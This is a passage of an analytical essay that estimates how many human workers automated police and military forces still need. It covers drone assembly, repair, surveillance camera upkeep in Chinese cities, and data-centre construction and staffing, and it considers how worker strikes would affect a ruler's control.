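Frequent redesign is probably a bigger obstacle to automation during a war. Nieczypor and Matuszak cite an estimate that jamming disabled up to 75% of drones on both sides in 2024. Manufacturers have responded with guidance software and with drones that trail an optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect. Ukraine's drone forces use more than 250 models. Vyrii values its line partly because the workers can switch quickly between configurations. Nine people might learn a new wiring layout in a morning, while engineers would have to rebuild an automated line's fixtures and retest it.

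Redesigning a drone can slow production even when people do the work. Russia cut drone production in July 2026 while it reconfigured its factories for the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5, according to Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russia's plans to produce Geran and other attack drones*. The earlier Geran-3 kept the Geran-2's airframe and changed the engine, so it presumably disrupted the airframe workers less.

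### Drones for a police force

The police force in the earlier example has 10,000 drones and buys 2,500 a year. A Ukrainian brigade needs that many FPV drones in a month. At Vyrii's pace, assembling 2,500 drones would take 1,125 hours, less than one person's working year.

Police drones would take longer to build than drones that fly only once, because they need sturdier bodies to fly every day for years and probably carry better cameras. At the 50 hours per drone assumed earlier, the police would need about 70 assemblers. The middle estimate for a Shahed is 420 hours, which is surely too high for a small patrol drone, but even then the police would need fewer than 600.

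With assembly as fast as Vyrii's, the multiplier k could exceed 300, so a small error in timing the assembly would cause a large error in the estimate. Counting the upstream hours directly is safer.

Police who face an unarmed population can keep the same model for years, which removes one obstacle to automated assembly. But 2,500 drones a year may be too few to justify an automated line. The police would more likely buy from a company that also supplies farmers and film crews, and the assemblers there would have very little leverage over the state. After a six-month strike, the police would still have seven-eighths of their drones, or a full fleet if they had kept 1,250 spares.

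## Operating, repairing and resupplying drones and robots

A police force with 10,000 drones can go six months without new ones, but only if people keep the existing ones working. Software now does part of the flying and driving, but people still do nearly all of the repair and most of the loading, inspection and delivery of parts.

### A machine's working week

Some machines already charge themselves. Starship Technologies makes small wheeled robots that deliver meals along pavements, and one of its engineers says in Pulse 2.0's *Starship* that they run for more than 18 hours and then recharge without help. Police drones can land on a dock, a weatherproof box that charges the battery or swaps it for a full one. Soldiers at the front mostly change batteries by hand. Robert Browdy, then commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, estimated in Ukrinform's *Robert “Magyar” Browdy* (2024) that watching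 one spot around the clock took 20 charged batteries per drone.

Soldiers also load the bombs and cargo. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) lists automatic loading and unloading among the improvements that Ukraine still needs.

The people who launch a drone may be hundreds of kilometres from the person who flies it. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a field team assembling heavy attack drones by headlamp within minutes. Someone turns the wooden propeller to start the petrol engine, and a pilot in a distant control room flies the drone over a satellite link. The US Air Force splits the work similarly for the MQ-9 Reaper, its large armed drone. A small crew near the runway handles take-off and landing, while another crew, usually in the United States, flies the mission.

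Software has changed the flight more than any other step. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and the software plans a route for each cargo drone so that they don't collide. The operator takes manual control only in the last minutes of the flight. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that another Ukrainian unit assigns five bombers to a single pilot to save manpower. These units are still exceptions. Bidochko writes that each extra drone generally needs another operator, and quotes a robot maker's estimate that at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous.

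A working drone can fly home by itself, but someone has to fetch a broken one. The problem is worse for ground robots, because losing the video link can strand one in a crater or on an exposed road.

Technicians inspect new drones before the first mission. The International Legion of Ukraine's *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions* describes technicians fitting propellers, flying the drones and checking which way each motor turns. A drone with a motor running backwards flips over at take-off, which is dangerous once it carries explosives. ArmyInform, a Ukrainian military news outlet, describes a marine workshop that modifies almost every new drone it receives. One soldier there assembles and solders, another looks after ground equipment, and a third installs the firmware (the drone's built-in software) and tests the result. Copying firmware takes no skill, but each drone has its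 own flight settings, and the wrong version makes a good drone hard to control.

Waiting for parts can take longer than the repair itself. Ukrainian soldiers estimate that about 200 models of ground robot are in use, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. One manufacturer replaces wheels at its own expense to cut repair time from a month to a week. Its financial director complains that buying a spare battery requires so many permissions that units find it easier to buy a new robot.

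### The people behind a Reaper

The US Air Force plans its drone staffing by patrol. A patrol keeps one aircraft over its target area at all times. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists four aircraft and 212 people for one patrol.

| Work | People per patrol |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Video and signals analysts | 42 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Pilots and sensor operators | 28 |
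| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Total | 212 |

Twenty of the 28 pilots and sensor operators fly the mission, and the other eight handle take-off and landing. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016), a study for the Pentagon, gives the same figure of twenty in its staffing rule for the Reaper and its smaller predecessor. The aircraft needs only one pilot and one sensor operator at a time, but the Air Force provides ten of each to cover nights, leave, paperwork and training.

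The number of people needed for a drone patrol depends on whom one counts. *Apples and Oranges*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives older Air Force figures of about 170 people for a Reaper patrol and about 260 for a patrol by the Global Hawk, an unarmed spy drone that flies higher. About 160 of the 260 are imagery analysts, so AI that can interpret video would reduce Global Hawk staffing far more than AI that can fly the aircraft.

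*Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that even the Air Force had too few drone pilots and sensor operators. Officials worried that private firms would hire the sensor operators away, and the training unit was so short of instructors that it temporarily shortened the course. A ruler with reliable autonomous aircraft would avoid these shortages.

Drones that flew without pilots would still need mechanics. Norton counts 65 patrols across the Air Force's large drones, or about 5,000 maintainers at 77 per patrol. The estimate is rough because a few of the patrols used Global Hawks. Norton also found that contractors were most common in maintenance at overseas bases. An airman who refuses to work can face a court martial, but a contractor can usually resign, so a ruler who relies on contractors has less control over the mechanics than over the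 pilots whom automation would replace.

### Workshops near the front

Browdy's regiment used to send broken bomber drones back to the manufacturer in Kyiv, which took two weeks and left crews that had only one or two with nothing to fly. The regiment persuaded the manufacturer to train the regiment's technicians, bought a stock of parts and ignored the warranty, since a bomber would probably be destroyed before it ran out. In one case a damaged drone reached the workshop a couple of hours after its mission and flew again five hours later.

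Browdy put the engineering service at 100 people, but it also made 20,000 anti-tank mines a month, so many of them were probably not repairing drones. The regiment flew about 100 missions for each bomber it lost, which gave mechanics many chances to work on the same aircraft. A crew used up 7.5 small reconnaissance drones in a month of 600 to 650 flights, or one every 80 to 87 flights. The crew also needed more than 75 different items to keep flying, from masts to winter tyres.

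Ground robots need similar workshops. *Inside a Secret Workshop Near Kharkiv, Ukrainian Soldiers Build Robots* (Zakharchenko, 2026) describes one where about a dozen soldiers build and repair them. Each robot costs around $5,500. A soldier there estimated that about 90% of the components survive a hit that stops the robot, so the workshop can sometimes return it to service the same day. Some robots make dozens of trips, while others do not return from their first. Bidochko cites a brigade that lost between two and five robots a day.

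In the best-known case of a robot replacing soldiers, a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldiers beside it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. The Lowy Institute describes a supply robot that made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip. If one operator had steered it throughout, the trips would have taken up about half of that person's working month.

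Most of the mechanics did not start as robot specialists. The marine brigade picked soldiers who understood electronics and could solder. *Master Technician, UGV Repair*, a Ukrainian military job advertisement, lists experience with cars, drones or electronics as an advantage and asks for a willingness to learn. A ruler facing a mechanics' strike could therefore recruit replacements from garages and phone-repair shops, although they would take longer to trace unfamiliar faults.

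### Docks and patrol robots

Police drones and robots spend more of their time on standby than military ones. A drone kept in a dock doesn't need an officer to drive it to the scene, unpack it and launch it. It still needs a remote operator, at least until software takes over that job, and a technician to replace worn propellers and batteries and clean the dock's landing surface.

The 36 hours of yearly upkeep per drone in the earlier example would cover a three-hour visit to each dock every month, including the drive. At that rate, a force with 10,000 docked drones would need 200 technicians, while keeping one technician on duty at all times at each of 200 drone bases takes about 970. Docks therefore save labour mainly because technicians don't have to wait on site for something to break, though they also spread the remaining technicians across a city.

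Four-legged patrol robots can walk back to a charger, but they have more parts that can fail than a small drone does. A typical robot has twelve powered joints, three in each leg, and each step jolts most of them. A four-rotor drone has four motors that spin freely in the air.

Engineers measure reliability as the mean time between failures, or total running time divided by the number of breakdowns. Public figures for legged and humanoid robots are scarce, and an hour-long demonstration is no substitute. Staffing depends heavily on reliability. Suppose a police force has 500 robots that each walk 20 hours a day, and each breakdown takes a technician two hours to repair. If a robot fails every 100 hours on average, there are 100 breakdowns a day and the force needs about 40 technicians. It needs about 400 if a robot fails every ten hours, and four if a robot fails every 1,000 hours.

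Humanoids probably belong towards the worse end for now. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a humanoid that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how frequent repairs may make a robot useless in large numbers even if it can do the job.

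### What driverless fleets need

Robotaxis are the largest test of how much human work remains when vehicles have no driver. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). Staffing those 70 posts around the clock would take roughly 340 employees, or one for every nine cars. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week.

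Waymo's remote agents mostly answer queries the software sends when a situation is confusing. They cannot steer the car, and only a team based in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Two of Waymo's four remote centres are in the Philippines. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, told Senator Markey's office that its remote staff cannot drive its vehicles either. A ruler could move the same kind of work abroad, where a domestic strike would not interrupt it, but would then depend on a foreign government and on the data link.

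Depot workers must clean seats and change tyres on site, since remote workers in the Philippines can't do these jobs. Waymo's figure covers remote assistance and leaves out depot workers, so it shows how far software has replaced drivers but not how many people a driverless fleet needs in total.

Delivery robots are a better example of the cost of local upkeep. Six years before the debate, Lee saw Starship's robots working well and expected them to spread everywhere. They have spread much more slowly, and he suspects that unreliable parts, repair labour and thin profits are among the reasons, though he can't say exactly why. Starship's engineer calls regulation one of the company's earliest and biggest hurdles, because each American state sets its own rules for pavement robots.

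Lee's explanation fits how the fleet is spread out. Starship Technologies reports more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations, or about ten per location. Ten robots would seldom keep a full-time mechanic busy, yet each site needs someone nearby to clean them and pick up any that tip over. A police force has the same problem in small towns, but it doesn't have to make a profit, so repair costs that limit a delivery company might not limit a ruler. Rules on pavement robots would not stop a ruler either.

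### Why pilots go before mechanics

A drone pilot works through a screen and controls, so software can receive the same video and send the same commands. Once the software works on one drone, the maker can copy it to the rest for almost nothing. A mechanic works by touch inside the machine, so replacing a mechanic takes a general-purpose robot, which would also need repair.

If software replaced everyone in the table except the leaders and the mechanics, the Reaper patrol would shrink from 212 people to 116, and the mechanics' share of the staff would rise from just over a third to two-thirds. Leadership would probably shrink too, which would raise that share further.

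Designers can still make repair easier by building machines from modules. When a robot's leg fails, a technician in the field replaces the whole leg and sends the broken one to a workshop. The robot is back at work within minutes, and the technician does not have to find the broken gear. Workshop staff do that later, with better tools and identical legs for comparison. Ukraine's 93rd Brigade has moved in this direction by fitting one standard control board to all its ground robots and limiting itself to ten models.

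Field technicians need less skill when they can repair a drone or robot by swapping modules, which makes the technicians easier to replace. Skilled fault-finding moves to a smaller group of bench workers, who would be easier both to organise and to guard. But a large store of spare modules would let field technicians keep making repairs for months after the bench workers walked out.

### Throwing machines away

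A ruler might avoid repairs altogether by buying machines cheap enough to discard, as small attack drones already are. These drones still need labour near the front, where workshops check and adapt them before their only flight. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. If a technician spent half an hour on each, which is a guess, the work would occupy about 670 people full-time. That is more than half as much labour as final assembly takes on the fastest Ukrainian line.

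Discarding police drones instead of maintaining them usually takes more labour in total. The force with 10,000 drones in the earlier example needs about 480 workers, 200 of them for upkeep. If it stopped all upkeep and its drones lasted six months instead of four years, it would have to buy 20,000 a year. At 200 hours of labour each, those drones would take about 2,200 people to make. The ruler would need 200 fewer technicians but more than 1,900 extra workers in factories and their suppliers.

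The result depends on how much labour it takes to build each drone. If it took 20 hours in total instead of 200, repairing drones and discarding them would require almost the same number of people. Discarding becomes sensible once factories are efficient enough, but it is politically attractive even before then, because a warehouse of 20,000 spare drones would keep the force running for a year without mechanics or factory workers, as long as the stored batteries stayed in good condition.

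The United States lost 24 Reaper drones over Iran, and a fully equipped one can cost $50 million, according to Air Force Times (2026). The manufacturer had closed the production line in 2025, so the Air Force depends on its mechanics to keep the surviving aircraft in service. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force wants a cheaper successor that is easy to mass-produce and whose losses it can more easily accept. Such an aircraft would shift work from maintenance to manufacturing.

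As long as a force repairs its machines, a strike by its mechanics can weaken it sooner than a strike by the workers who assemble them. If faults ground each police drone every six months on average, and occur at random, only about 37% of the drones would still fly six months into a mechanics' strike, compared with seven-eighths after a factory strike of the same length. Officers could slow the decline by taking parts from grounded drones to repair others, if some officers knew how to fit the parts.

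## Installing and maintaining surveillance networks

A surveillance camera on a pole wears out much more slowly than a drone, but it still needs upkeep. Some Chinese police contracts state how many technicians a network must have and how fast they must repair it. One technician looks after several hundred cameras. Far more people probably work with the footage than maintain the cameras.

### Poles, cables and disks

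To install a street camera, a crew usually digs a foundation, puts up a pole and connects it to the mains. The crew then runs an optical fibre to the pole or sets up a radio link, aims and focuses the camera, and registers it in the police's software. Servers in a computer room store the pictures on disks and analyse them.

Dirt and leaves block camera lenses, water gets into roadside cabinets, roadworks cut the fibre and disks wear out. Software now detects many of these faults. Under *Tender Requirements*, a Shanghai maintenance specification, the contractor sends a technician when a monitoring platform reports a fault. The technician has eight hours to repair an ordinary fault and four to repair core equipment. The platform saves some of the time spent looking for dead cameras, but a technician still has to make the repairs on site.

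Police in Beihai, a port city in southern China, sought a contractor to supply and run a camera network for three years. The order covers 3,560 cameras, 1,941 network lines, 290 switches and the electricity for the street equipment. The contractor must also remove 168 scrapped poles left from an earlier project and be ready to move at least 30 cameras.

The contractor has 60 days to get everything working. If it had to install every camera from scratch, and each took eight hours of labour (a guess), it would need about 60 people working every day. Afterwards, the contract requires only eight resident staff. Installers, like the builders of a chip plant, lose most of their leverage once they finish the job.

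### How many cameras China has

Beihai's network is part of Skynet, the programme that connects cameras in Chinese cities to the police. Sharp Eyes extends the network into villages, according to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese-language news. Sharp Eyes also covers some urban areas, and Wuhai, a city in Inner Mongolia, was one of its first 48 demonstration cities.

Comparitech, a technology research website, warns that estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China vary dramatically. It gives the same 700 million as Weber and assigns them all to Skynet. It takes its worldwide total of about a billion from the research firm IHS Markit. But IHS Markit projected only 540 million for China by the end of 2021, according to Chinascope's *626 Million Surveillance Cameras Are All over China*. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) cites a 2017 Chinese magazine article that put Skynet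 at 20 million.

The larger figures probably include cameras that belong to shops, landlords and schools. Fortune (2020), citing a study of procurement records, reported that officials in Xiqiao, a city of roughly 300,000 people, had installed just over 1,700 cameras since 2006. That is fewer than six per thousand residents, compared with 494 per thousand in Comparitech's national figure.

### Cameras per technician

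With 3,560 cameras and at least eight resident staff, Beihai has up to 445 cameras per technician. If each technician works 1,800 hours a year, a camera gets about four hours of technician time annually, a ninth of the 36 hours assumed earlier for a police drone. The ratio was almost the same in Wuhai, where 16 maintenance workers with five vehicles looked after more than 7,000 cameras, or about 440 each, according to the Wuhai police's *Sharp Eyes Self-Review* (2020).

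The real number of cameras per worker is lower because these counts omit some workers. The contractor's specialists may work elsewhere, and a telecoms company may send its own crew to repair a broken line. Separate staff can also maintain the central equipment. The police in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, budgeted 5.6 million yuan for this maintenance in *Maintenance of Sharp Eyes Central Equipment* (2026).

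If each technician maintains 440 cameras, a network of 20 million cameras would need about 45,000 technicians, and one of 700 million would need about 1.6 million. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of how many technicians the police would have to keep at work, since the owners of private cameras arrange their own repairs.

### Contractors and deadlines

Outside firms do much of the maintenance. In Wuhai, operators pay for, maintain and upgrade the cameras, while the government pays rent. This spares the city a large investment, but the police no longer employ the people who know the equipment.

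Contracts give the police other ways to control those people. The police in Shangjie (2026), a district of Zhengzhou, require the contractor to keep at least two workers on site, including on holidays. A technician must reach a fault within two hours and fix it within four. The police help supervise the workers' daily attendance, and the contractor must give a month's notice and get approval before replacing any of them.

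Beihai relies more on financial penalties. Its contractor has to keep cameras working at least 97% of the time, and a picture that freezes or shows mostly leaves counts as a failure. Ordinary repairs must take no more than four hours, or eight if they need parts. If a camera is out of service for more than 15 days, the contractor loses ten times that camera's daily share of the fee for each additional day.

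If a strike disabled every camera for 90 days, this penalty alone would come to about 68% of the three-year fee. The contract allows for roadworks, typhoons and planned power cuts, but it does not mention strikes. The contractor would therefore have a strong reason to settle quickly or hire replacements, and the police might not need to intervene.

### Cameras out of order

Beihai's target allows about 107 cameras to be out of service at any moment. Wuhai reported that 98% of cameras in important public areas and 95% in important industries were working. Those figures come from the police's review of their own project, which had received 17 million yuan from the central government, so they may be too high.

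Networks elsewhere have done much worse. A list from Medway Council, in south-east England, shows 68 of 121 public-space cameras out of action. The council estimated that repairing 37 priority cameras would cost at least about £67,000, or £1,800 each, which suggests that it lacked money rather than skilled workers. In Philadelphia, auditors found that only 32% of a sample of 202 police cameras worked properly, according to NBC Philadelphia. Many of the rest still produced a picture, but it was blurred or obstructed. The mayor disputed the audit.

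Beihai's staffing gives a rough idea of how quickly a network's cameras would fail during a strike. If each repair takes two hours, including travel, eight technicians can handle about two faults per camera a year. Faults presumably occur no more often than that, or the team would never catch up. If faults occurred randomly at that rate, about 85% of the cameras would still work after a month without repairs and 37% after six months.

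Failures in central equipment could disable a network much faster than failures of individual cameras, because one broken switch or storage server can cut off many cameras at once. The few people who maintain this equipment probably have more leverage than the larger number who climb poles to service cameras.

### Damage by the public

Damage by protesters can create far more repair work than ordinary wear does. In 2023 opponents of London's charge on polluting vehicles damaged or stole hundreds of the cameras that enforce it. In August 2019 protesters in Hong Kong damaged about 20 of the city's first 50 "smart" lampposts, which carried cameras and other sensors.

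If people damaged 100 of Beihai's cameras in one night, and each took 16 hours of work to replace, the eight technicians would need five weeks to replace them all, even if they did nothing else. In that time, at two faults per camera a year, about 600 other cameras would break down and go unrepaired, six times the number originally damaged. A ruler who expected repeated damage would need a much larger maintenance workforce.

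The effect depends on the size of the network, though, and a government can keep adding cameras. Hong Kong had installed about 5,000 police cameras by the end of 2025 and plans to have 60,000 by 2028, according to TVB News (2026). At Beihai's ratio, 135 technicians could maintain all 60,000, and losing 20 of those technicians would hardly affect the work.

### The people behind the alerts

Until recently, people had to watch surveillance footage, but software now lets police carry out a kind of surveillance they could never have staffed. *Phase Three Maintenance Services*, a separate contract from the Beihai police for 2026 to 2028, provides for software that can process 24.5 million biometric images a day. Glancing at each image for one second would occupy about 1,400 full-time staff, and they could not compare every face with a long list of suspects.

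AI has also changed how officers search recordings. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) describes systems that let intelligence officers type a request, such as for two men exchanging a bag or a car that keeps passing the same place. According to Nasha Niva, a manager at Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, told the Financial Times that police no longer have to spend hours going through recordings.

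Chinese local authorities are adding such models to millions of old cameras, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. When the analysis runs on a server, engineers can upgrade many cameras without visiting them. But newer systems can also analyse the pictures inside the camera, and then someone has to go and fit new equipment. Three hundred of the cameras in Beihai's Skynet contract must each be able to store at least 100,000 facial images and compare passers-by with them.

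Hong Kong's police turned on face recognition across their camera network on 16 November 2026. The system also monitors crowds and reads number plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). The police told Zhao that officers will still assess whatever the system flags before deciding what to do (*Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, 2026).

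The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how often the software raises an alert. If one in 100,000 of Beihai's images triggered an alert, there would be 245 alerts a day, which two people could check at two minutes each. If one in 1,000 did, the police would need about 165 reviewers. A ruler could do without reviewers by acting on every alert, but would then send police after many of the wrong people.

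Other workers label the images used to train the software, such as by marking which figure is carrying a bag. They can work from another city or country and do most of the labelling before the police start using the system. A strike by labellers would delay improvements but would not stop a network that already works.

Home visits are harder to automate. Chinese cities divide neighbourhoods into small "grids" and assign local workers to each. Grid workers check who lives where, report disputes and visit people the police have listed. ASIS International's *The Rise of the Surveillance State* describes grid management as part of the groundwork for the camera network.

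A city like Xiqiao would need about four technicians for its 1,700 cameras at Beihai's ratio. If each grid worker covered 300 households of three people, the city would need more than 330 grid workers. That grid worker ratio is hypothetical, but even a system with far fewer grid workers would employ many more people to visit residents than to repair cameras.

Surveillance software can create more work for officials. Police in Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints and officials' visits and flags people for investigation. According to a leaked government bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. If two officials had spent an hour on each person, the work would have occupied about 1,200 officials full-time that week.

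By 2026 AI had taken over much of the viewing and searching, but people still had to enter flats to see who was living there. Cameras can replace some visits. Chinascope reports that people designated as "key personnel" can have several cameras directly outside their doors. These record who comes and goes, but hearing what is said inside still requires a visitor, an informer or a microphone.

### Sensors that other people maintain

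A ruler may need few camera technicians because so many people already own and maintain devices with sensors, such as phones, cars and security cameras. People charge their own phones and replace them when they break, and shopkeepers repair their cameras because they want to catch thieves.

Governments can connect these devices to their own networks. The Chinese State Council's *Regulation on the Management of Public Security Video Image Information Systems* (2025) set national rules for video systems in public places. The Beijing police then told the managers of shopping centres, schools, hospitals, stations and car parks to register their systems. Comparitech reports that police in Bangalore have mapped more than 535,000 public and private cameras, while Lahore has mapped 400,000 private ones.

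When police register a camera on a map, they know where to ask for footage but do not necessarily get a live picture. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Office has registered more than 1,700 cameras in this way and has direct access to another 2,900. Its own technicians, or a contractor's, have to maintain the direct connections.

Phones may reveal more than any of these cameras. According to a United Nations report that HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, summarises, the payment and messaging services WeChat and Alipay produce comprehensive digital footprints. The report also describes how everyday tasks leave protesters in Hong Kong open to police tracking. Turning off the phone would avoid some of this, but the user would also lose access to its services.

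| What the police want to know | Devices that others maintain | What fixed police sensors add |
|---|---|---|
| Where a known person goes | Phones, connected cars, payment apps | Sightings when the person carries no phone and pays in cash |
| Whom that person contacts | Phones and messaging accounts | Evidence of meetings without phones |
| What happened at a shop or front door | Shop cameras and doorbells | Views of places no private owner watches |
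| Who is in a crowd | Phones, if people bring them | Faces of people who left theirs at home |
| Who visits a listed person | Phones and neighbours' doorbells | A permanent view of the door |

Privately owned devices therefore reduce the leverage of camera technicians, but the police still depend on the workers who run the mobile network and the payment company's servers. A strike by these workers would affect the public as well as the police.

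Phone owners are numerous but have limited leverage. Millions could leave their phones at home on the day of a protest, but few could do without them for months. If police technicians stopped work, officers could still track most people they had already identified through their phones and payments. As cameras failed, officers would find it harder to identify strangers in a public square, unless they had enough drones to cover the gaps.

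## Building and running the data centres

Camera footage and phone records are of little use to the police until computers analyse them. Some of those computers are inside the drone, robot or camera, and others are in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of servers and the equipment to power and cool them. A large data centre takes thousands of people to build and a few hundred to run. If its technicians stopped coming to work, most of its servers would probably still work six months later, as long as the power and cooling kept running.

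### What an automated force needs to compute

A drone that follows someone down a street has to react within a fraction of a second, so it runs its model on a small onboard chip, which keeps working when the connection to the data centre fails. A strike by data centre workers would therefore not ground the drone, though officers might lose the central search they use to find out whom to follow.

Analysing footage centrally takes more computing. The Beihai police contract requires software that can process about 280 images a second. A single modern server could probably keep up if it only had to match faces. Using an AI model to interpret what people are doing in live video takes far more computing. If one H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, can process video from 50 cameras, which is a guess, Beihai's 3,560 cameras would need about 71 chips, or nine servers with eight chips each.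 The 20 million cameras in the lower estimate for China would need 400,000 chips.

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it does its task well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used about 16,000 chips to train its Llama 3 language model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later work with around 100,000. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so companies put them in the same building or in nearby buildings. A national camera network might need even more chips, but the police could spread them over hundreds of sites.

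A ruler who is content with existing models does not need to train new ones. Police can add a wanted person's face to a watch list without retraining the model, because the software only stores a numerical description of the face and compares other faces with it. Existing models can also run on old equipment. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a language model with 70 billion parameters running on second-hand chips that cost $60 each. An army would need to retrain its models more often than a police force, since its enemies keep changing their equipment and tactics.

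### Building and staffing Abilene

OpenAI's first Stargate campus, at Abilene in Texas, is one of the largest AI sites in the world. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that all eight buildings were operating by 1 November 2026, 29 months after builders began clearing land. The campus can supply 824 megawatts, not counting cooling, to its computers, which have the capacity of about a million H100s. The 20 million Chinese cameras would use about two-fifths of that.

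Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site in Texas, counted more than 5,600 construction workers there each day in 2025 (*An inside look at the Abilene AI data center*, 2025). It later put the number at 7,000 (w.media, *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*). Oracle, which owns the chips, gives a total of 9,000 construction jobs, but that may include people who worked there at different times.

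Estimates of the permanent staff differ more. The city's development agency expected 400 direct jobs, with at least 50 in each building (*Project Radiance*, 2025). Oracle expects 1,000 (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, 2026). At 824 megawatts, these estimates equal 49 and 121 permanent staff per 100 megawatts. The campus had between 7 and 18 builders on site for each expected permanent job.

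Both figures are forecasts, and both bodies had reason to promise plenty of jobs, since the city was giving the project an 85% tax reduction. Plans for other sites mostly suggest small permanent staffs too. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects hundreds of permanent jobs at a two-gigawatt site in Pecos, Texas, which would be fewer than 50 per 100 megawatts. Meta plans for more than 4,000 builders and 300 permanent staff in El Paso. Amazon is an exception, planning 2,250 construction jobs and 750 permanent ones in northwest Louisiana.

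If an average of 5,000 people worked at Abilene throughout the 29 months, which is a guess, they did about 12,000 person-years of work. A permanent staff of 1,000 would take 12 years to do as much work, and a staff of 400 would take 30 years.

At Abilene's ratios, the servers for 20 million cameras would need 160 to 390 permanent staff, compared with about 45,000 technicians to maintain the cameras. The server staff can be this small largely because the servers are concentrated. If the police spread them over 300 cities and kept one technician on duty at all times in each, they would need nearly 1,500 technicians.

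### The shortage of electricians

Electricians do much of the work of building a data centre. Their union told The Texas Tribune that electrical subcontractors receive 45% to 70% of the construction budget. Texas has about 71,000 electricians. If half of the 7,000 builders at the Abilene campus were electricians, which is a guess, they were equivalent to about 5% of the state's total, though some came from other states.

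The shortage of electricians is hard to fix quickly because a licence takes years of apprenticeship, and a third of American electricians are between 50 and 70. A contractor in Abilene who could pay $20 an hour lost five workers to the data centre, which paid $35. By November 2026, electricians were leaving Abilene for sites that paid at least triple, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), which cites CNBC.

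Builders can reduce the work on site by assembling equipment elsewhere. At Abilene, a subsidiary of the electrical contractor Rosendin supplied 60% of the electrical infrastructure as modules, according to ACP's *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale and Collaboration*. Texas has also made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences.

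Electricians could therefore slow a ruler who wanted to build several campuses at once, but they would have much less leverage over one who could take over existing data centres from private companies. Two-fifths of the Abilene campus would give a police force a great deal of computing, and a government could requisition it without any new construction.

### Finding and replacing faulty parts

Once a data centre is running, software finds most of the faults and technicians make the repairs. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google does this. Monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline and runs hours of tests on it. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, including chips, memory, network equipment and cables. An AI system, also called HardwareDx, works out which part is faulty and prescribes a repair, which a technician carries out. Often the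 technician only has to unplug a part and plug it back in. If the machine fails its tests again, the system prescribes another repair. After a set number of failed attempts, expert technicians take over.

HardwareDx cut downtime by 18.3% on one class of machine compared with Google's earlier hand-written rules. It is also a working example of AI-directed labour, since the technician no longer has to diagnose the fault. Google still needs experts to handle the hard cases and label examples of faults, which takes many months for each new kind of machine.

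Some repairs also depend on outside firms. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of AI chips in which some faults need only a software restart, others need the power switched off and on, and others require handing the machine to its supplier. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that an outside firm's servicing schedule was the main cause of delay at a cluster with about 2,000 AI chips. A ruler who kept his own technicians loyal could still lose machines if a foreign supplier stopped repairing them or sending new chips.

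Other staff look after the building. At Abilene, a million gallons of water circulate through closed pipes in each of the eight buildings, carrying heat from the chips to chillers that release it into the air. Workers service the pumps and chillers, test the water and treat it to prevent corrosion. The campus also has gas turbines for use when the grid fails, and these need their own mechanics.

### How often servers fail

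Training runs provide the best public record of failures, because one fault usually stops the whole job. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. About 78% had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. If each server held eight chips, there were nearly four interruptions a day per 1,000 servers.

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a newer job with about 32,000 chips. Meta had reduced failures of the chips' processors, partly by removing unreliable ones, and memory had become the most common cause of interruptions. With 100,000 chips, they put failures at one every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as the smaller job would suggest. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one about every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size.

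Most interruptions did not need an engineer, because Meta's software detected the bad server and restarted the job without it. Corrupted calculations, which caused 37 interruptions, were harder to deal with. Engineers spent between several hours and several days investigating each one, and traced them all to seven servers. A ruler who only runs existing models needs fewer such engineers, because when a server in a camera network fails, the others can keep running and take over its cameras.

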